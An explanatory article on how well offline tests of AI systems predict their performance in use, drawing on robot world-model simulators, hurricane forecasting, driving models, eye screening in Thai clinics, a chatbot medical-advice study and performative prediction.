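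The gains were largest where the model only had to predict a change of viewpoint. On the robot-arm tasks, the best gain was four extra successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. A weaker starting policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, but Zhang and colleagues note that results also depend on the programs that propose and choose the plans.

The study's best-known finding is that visual quality did not guarantee success. Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion weights, makes attractive clips and raised recognition accuracy to 58.3%. SVD, with 1.5 billion weights, reached 61.0% after further training on recordings of actions and their results. The difference between the two could be chance, given only 551 episodes, but the same kind of training also improved Wan2.1's recognition accuracy to 62.6% and raised its success at finding places from 38.2% to 45.1%.

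The ranking of two models can also reverse from one environment to another. After the extra training, Wan2.1 beat a smaller model, LTX-Video, by 62.6% to 57.5% at recognition, but LTX-Video led by 48.6% to 48.2% at answering questions, a difference too small to mean much. Success at recognition did correlate with controllability, measured by how closely the predicted views matched the views that the agent's actions produced.

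### Errors that build up

Suppose a simulator has a 1% chance each second of making a mistake that changes the outcome, such as showing the cup passing through the gripper. An 8-second run then has a 92% chance of avoiding such mistakes (0.99 to the power 8), a 30-second run 74%, and a one-minute run 55%. Halving the error rate raises the one-minute figure only to 74%. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the mistakes as independent. After one mistake, the model continues from an image unlike those in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

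A policy on a real robot can recover from a missed grasp because the camera shows where the cup is. In a learned simulator, the policy sees only the generated cup. If that cup drifts from where the real one would be, the policy may follow it and pick it up, and the run counts as a success even though the real gripper would have missed.

In *MA-WAM* (2026), predicted rewards ranked possible futures reliably 8 steps ahead but less well at 16. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) used 2,958 recordings of a real robot to test whether Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC favours the actions that the robot actually took to reach a later state. The model did so one step ahead but was close to chance at 10. The recordings came from a different source than the model's training data, so it may do better on recordings more like that data.

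Google DeepMind's 8-second runs leave this problem largely untested. Its researchers describe consistent runs of a minute or more as a remaining technical goal. *ProWorld* reports coherent runs of over half a minute. Ma and colleagues studied seven video models and more than 324,000 simulated runs paired with real ones, and they conclude that long-run consistency and control matter more than short-term realism.

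### Actions that the model ignores

A world model may predict the next image well while making little use of the commanded action. In most recordings, an arm that is moving towards a cup goes on to grasp it. As *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out, the motion so far can therefore reveal the next action, and the model can predict the grasp without using the command. If a new policy stops the arm halfway, such a model may still show it grasping the cup.

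Zhang and colleagues saw video models in unfamiliar surroundings predict what usually happens in their training videos, regardless of the commands they were given. One remedy, described in Papernotes' account of WorldGym, is to hide the actions from the model in some training examples. Developers can then compare its predictions with and without the action and amplify the difference.

Training the simulator on recordings of failures also helps. *ProWorld* fits a straight line to its results, which predicts a simulated success rate of about 18% for a policy that always fails on the real robot. Adding failures to the training data lowered this to about 11%. The simulator still slightly underestimated good policies, with the new line predicting 84% for a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time.

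A simple offline test is to start from one image and give the model several different commands. In their first study, Quevedo and colleagues commanded movements along one axis at a time, a pattern absent from the training data, and the generated arm followed the commands closely. The model generated objects less reliably, and in one video an orange vanished. Correct arm movements are therefore weak evidence that the model correctly predicts what happens when the arm touches something.

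### Policies that exploit mistakes

The exploitability gap is the amount by which a chosen plan falls short of the model's prediction. It tends to grow as the planner compares more plans. Suppose every available plan would succeed half the time, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the planner compares three plans, the highest estimate will average about 58%. If it compares 1,000, the highest estimate will average about 82%, though the chosen plan will still succeed only half the time.

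This may partly explain why more simulation helped in World-in-World, where agents compared only two or three plans at a time. Raising the average number of simulated futures from 3 to 11 per episode improved SVD's recognition accuracy from 53.4% to 61.0%. By contrast, Reka's *WorldModelGym* estimates that planners based on random sampling test about 10,000 futures per step.

When a planner fails, it may never have considered a good plan, or it may have considered one but scored a worse one higher. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates these cases by scoring a plan that is known to work. If the planner's own score ranks that plan below the failed one, a longer search won't help. In one setting, the score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 when applied to images of what really followed, but only 0.54, close to guessing, when applied to the world model's predictions of those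 images, so the problem was in the predictions rather than the scoring rule.

Policies trained inside a world model can exploit it too, but they don't always. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a policy for the game LunarLander entirely inside a world model built from 872 games played by people. The policy averaged 190 points in the actual game, about the same as a policy trained directly in the game on 65 times as much data, which averaged 184.

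Even this success doesn't show that the world model is accurate everywhere. Reka notes that a policy trained inside a model can learn to avoid situations that the model gets wrong. Its test instead uses a policy trained beforehand in the real environment (here, a game or a physics simulator). The policy then acts in that environment but sees only the world model's predicted images. If it normally scores 200 points and now scores 150, the model has preserved 75% of the policy's performance. This test can't use old recordings, because the environment has to respond to the policy's actions.

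### Choosing a world model from recorded data

Developers often save dozens of versions of a world model during training and want to pick the best without running any of them in a closed loop. The obvious method is to choose the version with the lowest prediction error on held-out recordings, but one-step error was a poor guide in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026). A version with a one-step error of 0.116 reached distant goals in 26% of trials, while one with an error of 0.829 reached them in 80%. The paper describes success as inversely related to accuracy, but a third version, with an error of 0.410, did worst at 14%.

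*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that, on a task where a robot pushes a block, a model's predictions kept improving during training while its planning did not. The model predicted and planned worse in parts of the table that the recordings rarely covered. Planning there improved after the first round of further training and then got worse, while predictions kept improving.

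Measures designed for planning do better, but may work for only one kind of planner. *VIScore* (2026) proposes an offline score. In the combined results from three tasks, the score's correlation with planning success was 0.81 under each of two planners but 0.12 under a third.

Smolyanskiy and Shock made the broadest search, training world models for LunarLander many times and testing saved versions with a planner in the actual game. In some training runs, the planner's score rose and then collapsed while the models' error on held-out recordings kept falling. With the same configuration and random seed, the score collapsed on one type of graphics card, ending at an average of −32 points, but not on another, where it ended at 158.

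Smolyanskiy and Shock computed 27 offline measures and summarised each in four ways, such as its final value or its trend, giving 108 candidates for predicting a collapse. Across 17 training runs, the best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 with the planner's performance. But a search through 108 candidates will find some high correlations by luck, and 0.82 was not high enough to rule that out. On 12 new runs, the same candidate's correlations were −0.17 and −0.09. They also withdrew their earlier claim, based on a single training run, that a measure of their own could select good versions.

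Smolyanskiy and Shock argue that offline measures fail to predict collapses because they test the model on recorded situations, or on short simulations that start from them, whereas a collapse develops over hundreds of steps that the planner chooses. The model also badly underestimated the penalty for crashing. A crash loses 100 points, but when the model simulated one 25 steps ahead, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. The evidence comes from one simple game, so a useful offline measure may still exist for other tasks. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a small number of closed-loop tests instead of relying on offline measures.

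A closed-loop test can also lead people to blame the wrong component. A planner may plan 25 steps ahead, carry out five of them and then plan again. If it scores only the predicted position at step 25, a plan that waits for 20 steps and then hurries to the goal scores as well as one that sets off immediately. The planner could choose to wait every time it replans and never reach the goal, even with a perfect world model.

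Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this mismatch in timing can make a usable model look bad. They restored performance on two standard tasks by scoring the last step that the controller would carry out, and adding up the score along the way helped on more of the standard tasks. Neither change was enough on a navigation task where heading straight for the goal leads the wrong way. With the best score of this kind, the controller reached the goal in 26.5% of trials, compared with 79% to 93% for a method that set intermediate targets.

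### How many real runs a simulator needs

None of these studies establishes a minimum. The number depends on how often the simulator and the robot agree, which a tester can measure by starting both from the same position.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 35 of 50 simulated runs but only 30 of the 50 matching real ones, and the outcomes differ in only five pairs. The simulator overestimates the success rate by about 10 percentage points. If the policy succeeds in 70% of another 1,000 simulated runs, the corrected estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 50 real runs alone would give a margin of 14 points, and getting it down to 9 without a simulator would take about 120 real runs. The simulator replaces fewer real runs when its outcomes differ from the real ones more often.

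The correction applies only to the policy that supplied the real runs, so a policy that behaves differently needs its own. In the first study by Quevedo and colleagues, the world model's estimate was about 24 points too low for OpenVLA and 41 points too high for the mildly noisy version. Using real runs of OpenVLA to correct the estimate for the noisy version would have made it worse.

Finding possible dangers takes fewer real runs than estimating a success rate, because one real run that shows unsafe behaviour is enough to confirm the danger. Google DeepMind's researchers used edited scenes to look for such behaviour in simulation. In one simulated run, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, a robot told to close a laptop did so with scissors lying on it. The researchers then staged the scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. An absence of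 accidents in the simulator doesn't establish that the robot is safe, since the simulator may be wrong about the kind of contact that causes accidents.

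## How offline results compared with results in use

Researchers in weather forecasting, driving and medicine have tested AI systems on old records, then tested the same kind of system in use or in a closer imitation of use. The offline results predicted the later results well for hurricane tracks and poorly for driving. In medicine, they predicted fairly well what the models could diagnose but were a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

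### Hurricanes: a forecast does not move the storm

Forecasting a hurricane doesn't change its path, so a tester only has to wait a few days to check the forecast. The model's forecasts also can't create unfamiliar weather, so past storms are a reasonable sample of the ones it will be used to predict.

Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms, then tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, with an error of around 100 km in the storm's position.

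The US National Hurricane Center began using the model during the 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's live forecasts with the Center's official ones and with those of other models. Each row below covers the same set of forecasts for all three, and errors are average distances in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Region and lead time | Forecasts | Official | DeepMind | European physics model |
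|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 |

Across both regions, DeepMind's three-day error averaged 57 nautical miles (about 105 km), so the offline figure was about right. The model did less well on wind strength. Its three-day error equalled the official error in the Atlantic (14.6 knots) and was larger in the eastern Pacific (12.9 knots, against an official error of 10.5).

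Even a whole season is a small test. The 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic came from at most 11 named storms, because the model wasn't available for the first two. The Center issues a new forecast every six hours, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. The official forecasters' slight lead at five days is therefore very weak evidence that they forecast better than the model.

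Live forecasts also have a deadline, which a backtest can easily leave out. The Center publishes each forecast three hours after the observations it starts from, but the main American physics model takes about four hours to finish, so forecasters have to use its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. A backtest that used the newest run would overstate how much the model helps them.

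The 2026 season began much like the previous one. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days, while its errors in storm strength were about the same. But its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The official forecasts moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought they had settled on the right track sooner, even though DeepMind's average error was lower. Consistency matters to officials deciding on an evacuation. Average error doesn't measure it, but a tester could do so offline by comparing successive forecasts for the same hour.

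In October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). One storm is weak evidence, as the National Hurricane Center's science officer told Freedman (2025) in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, after a similar success with Hurricane Melissa. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the official forecasters deliberately followed DeepMind's model closely. When forecasters do that, a small gap between their errors and the model's no longer shows how well they would forecast without it.

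### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model that is accurate on average could still fail on the most dangerous storms, because they are rare. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, with and without storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean region still showed some skill there, so what the model learned in one ocean carried over to another.

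This offline test found a weakness that the usual offline score had missed. While Melissa was still a Category 1 hurricane, the Center predicted that it would reach Category 5, relying partly on DeepMind's model. That forecast is consistent with the test result, because the model had learned from decades of storm records that include earlier Category 5 storms.

Newer models still tend to underestimate the intensity of strong storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, a Google DeepMind model, placed more probability near the storm's actual position than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast, another DeepMind model, both underestimated the strongest winds.

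Part of the problem may be that many AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a grid, which underestimates the peak winds in cyclones. A tester who also checked forecasts against ERA5 would give a model credit for repeating that error. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast remained closer to ERA5's range of intensities even after further training on data with stronger winds.

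The European centre's own AI model had an extreme form of this weakness. In 2025 it predicted tracks better than the centre's physics model but showed basically no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The centre has since trained a second system to predict and correct the first one's errors. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the corrected forecasts were comparable to those of leading systems on 2025 storms kept out of training. Local 10 reports that the correction cut intensity error by a factor of three. That result comes from a test on past storms, so future seasons will show whether the correction works as well in live forecasts.

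### Driving: the model chooses what it sees next

Unlike a storm forecast, a driving model's output affects what happens next, because it steers the car. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator. Offline, they measured how far each model's steering differed from an expert program's on recorded drives. They then had the models drive in the simulator, with 25 trips in each test. The main results come from a town and weather not used in training.

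With recordings from a single forward-facing camera, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed had an absolute value of only 0.39. One model crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while another with a similar error completed most of its trips.

An average error hides mistakes that last a second but end the trip. It also doesn't show whether errors cancel out. A car moving at 10 metres a second and pointing 1° to the left of the road drifts about 17 cm sideways each second, or 1.7 metres in ten seconds, which is enough to leave its lane. If it alternates between 1° left and 1° right, it stays roughly in the middle, but its average error is the same. Codevilla and colleagues therefore expected that adding up errors over successive moments would predict driving success better, and were surprised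 to find that it didn't.

Changing the recordings helped more. A normal recording shows only what a good driver sees, so it can't be used to test what a model would do after drifting towards the kerb. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers added drives in which the expert recovered after random disturbances had pushed the car off course. It rose to 0.77 when they also used images from two side cameras, each turned 30° away from the road ahead, which show roughly what the car would see if it were pointing the wrong way.

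The researchers calculated these correlations after discarding the half of the models with the largest offline errors. Narrowing the range usually lowers a correlation, so 0.39 describes how well the test distinguishes among reasonably good models. It may be better at identifying terrible ones. The choice of error measure also mattered. In 12 comparisons between settings, squared error identified the best driver six times, while a measure that counted only errors that were large relative to the steering required did so ten times.

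Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that a planner with a much better offline score drove worse in simulation. A planner receives the positions of the road and other vehicles and chooses a path. In the open-loop test, which compares the planned path with the one a human driver took, a simple neural network scored 86 out of 100 and a rule-based planner scored 42. In closed-loop simulation, where each planner had to drive, the network scored 50 to 54 and the rule-based planner scored 92 to 93.

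Copying a human's path over the next few seconds is therefore a different skill from driving safely. A planner that slows down a little earlier than the human did loses points in the open-loop test, even if it would have arrived without trouble. The neural network could predict much of the human's path by continuing the car's recent motion, but that doesn't help a car correct its own mistakes.

The closed-loop scores are also flawed. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' paths in a simulation where the other cars reacted, those paths scored only 80, less than the rule-based planner. The simulated cars followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, so they didn't always move as the real cars had, and the human paths no longer suited the traffic. The winning planner was built on the same rule, which may have made that traffic easier for it. The closed-loop test is more relevant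 than the open-loop one, but a score of 92 on it doesn't show that the planner drives better than people.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found an even weaker link between offline and closed-loop results in simulation than earlier studies had. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, partly addressed the problem by extending the idea behind the side cameras. They used real recordings to generate images of what the car would have seen from nearby positions, at other angles and speeds, and gave most weight to the images closest to where the model's own plan would have taken the car. The resulting scores explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop test.

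An offline test can thus cover some of the situations that a model's own mistakes create, if someone has recorded or generated them. But these studies mostly tried to predict results in another simulation, and as with robot simulators, someone still has to compare that simulation with the real world.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease, developed from the 2016 program, on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 97% of the cases that needed a specialist, compared with 74% for the human graders, and correctly cleared 96% of the others, compared with 98% for the graders. But the test included only photographs clear enough to grade.

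Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade. Good photographs require a dark room so that the pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that nurses could darken. The system also needed an internet connection, and when one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened only 100 of the about 200 patients it had expected.

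Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital. Suppose 1,000 patients attend and 100 have the disease. From the offline test, a planner would expect about 133 referrals, 97 correct and 36 false alarms. If the system rejects the photographs of 21% of the patients, it refers those 210 people as well as about 105 of the rest. The hospital then receives about 315 patients instead of 133, most of them because their photographs were rejected. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they expected the journey to be a burden.

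The diagnoses remained accurate in use. When Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, the system detected sight-threatening disease with an accuracy of 94.7%, about the same as the retina specialists who checked its work. The offline claim about reading clear photographs was therefore sound, but it did not cover how the system would fit into a clinic's daily work.

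The researchers could have caught part of this offline by keeping the blurred photographs in the test set, which would have shown how often the system rejected them. But nobody had a record of how nurses responded to rejections, because the system had never rejected a photograph in front of them.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured people's responses directly in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the likely conditions and the right next step for each, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

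Given the full text of the scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the participants without a chatbot.

Many participants left out symptoms that the written scenario had mentioned, so the model was answering a different question from the one in the offline test. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but among several others, and participants didn't always choose the right one. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model. Neither these conversations nor the models' scores on medical exam questions predicted how badly real people would do.

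These models are out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache knows things about it that a written scenario leaves out, but may also be frightened or confused. Still, the study shows that a model's accuracy on complete descriptions can't be used to measure the accuracy of the people who use it, since the gap between the two (94.9% and 34.5%) is far too large for chance to explain.

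### Predictions that change what they predict

People can also respond to a prediction in a way that makes it false. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict.

Suppose a navigation app predicts the morning delay at the Millbrook bridge. In the old records, from before the app existed, the delay was always 30 minutes, so a model that predicts 30 gets a perfect offline score. But once drivers can see the prediction, some of them take the detour. If each predicted minute shortens the actual delay by half a minute, then

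actual delay = 30 − 0.5 × predicted delay.

A prediction of 30 minutes now leads to a delay of 15. If the developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 15, fewer drivers avoid the bridge, and the delay is 22.5 minutes. Further retraining gives delays of 18.75 and then 20.6 minutes, and the predictions approach 20. A prediction of 20 produces a delay of 20, so the model is now accurate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged.

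If drivers react more strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose each predicted minute shortens the delay by 1.5 minutes, down to a minimum of zero. A prediction of 30 empties the bridge, a prediction of zero fills it again, and the model alternates between the two forever, although a prediction of 12 would have been right. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

ε < γ / β.

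Here ε measures how far the outcomes shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors as the model changes, and β limits how quickly the penalty's slope can change. For squared error in the bridge example, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1 to meet the condition. It is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

No amount of data from before the app existed could have revealed either value of ε. Hurricane forecasters face the same problem when they predict people's behavior rather than the storm's path, because a warning changes how many cars are on the evacuation route.

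Outcomes can also be misleading when people have acted on the model's predictions. Suppose a hospital model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of getting worse. Doctors respond by treating them all early, and only ten get worse. The new records make it look as though the model overstated the risk fourfold, but early treatment kept 30 patients from getting worse. If the developers retrain the model on those records, it will give similar patients a 10% risk. Doctors may then stop treating them early, and 40 in every 100 will get worse.

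### Where trials fall short

A randomised trial would avoid this mistake. If the hospital showed doctors the warnings for half the patients, chosen at random, the difference between the groups would show the warnings' effect. But withholding a warning may harm someone, and the trial would have to be large. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, it would need about 13,500 patients in each group.

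Small trials can give misleading results by chance. If a trial has 32 patients in each group and a fifth of all patients die regardless of treatment, the groups will differ by four deaths or more over a quarter of the time. A developer could easily conclude from that difference that the model had helped or harmed patients. A hospital with 100,000 old records can measure a model's accuracy very precisely, but not the effect of using it.

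Results in use can also mislead because conditions change. In the Atlantic in 2025, official three-day forecasts of hurricane strength had errors 45% larger than the average for the previous five years, but that year's storms intensified unusually often. A simple statistical baseline, which uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms, did even worse, with errors 65% above its own average. Relative to this baseline, the official forecasts had improved, with errors 50% smaller than the baseline's, compared with 43% smaller over the previous five years. Cangialosi and colleagues could see this only because they ran the baseline on the same storms.

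Patients who take part in a clinic's study may differ from those who don't. If nurses steer patients who live far away out of a screening study, the study will include too many who live near a hospital, and it may overestimate how many patients would attend a follow-up appointment. Randomly assigning the remaining patients would make the comparison between groups fair, but the study would still include too few patients who live far away.

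A model may be obsolete before a trial ends, as with forecasting tests that wait for the outcome. By the time Bean and colleagues published their results, the companies had released successors to the models in the trial, and a developer can't recruit another 1,298 people for each new version.

A live test may be impossible for rare disasters. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. If the developers changed the software in the meantime, the earlier miles would count for less. If the cars were much more dangerous than human drivers, people would die before the test showed it.

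Recordings can cover far more rare cases than a road trial can. If a child runs out from between parked cars once in 10,000 trips, a trial of 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of including no such case. An archive of five million trips would contain about 500, and a tester could show all of them to every new version of the model. The recordings wouldn't show whether the car would have stopped in time on a wet road, or what the driver behind would have done. But if the model doesn't detect the child, the tester can reject it without putting a car on the road.
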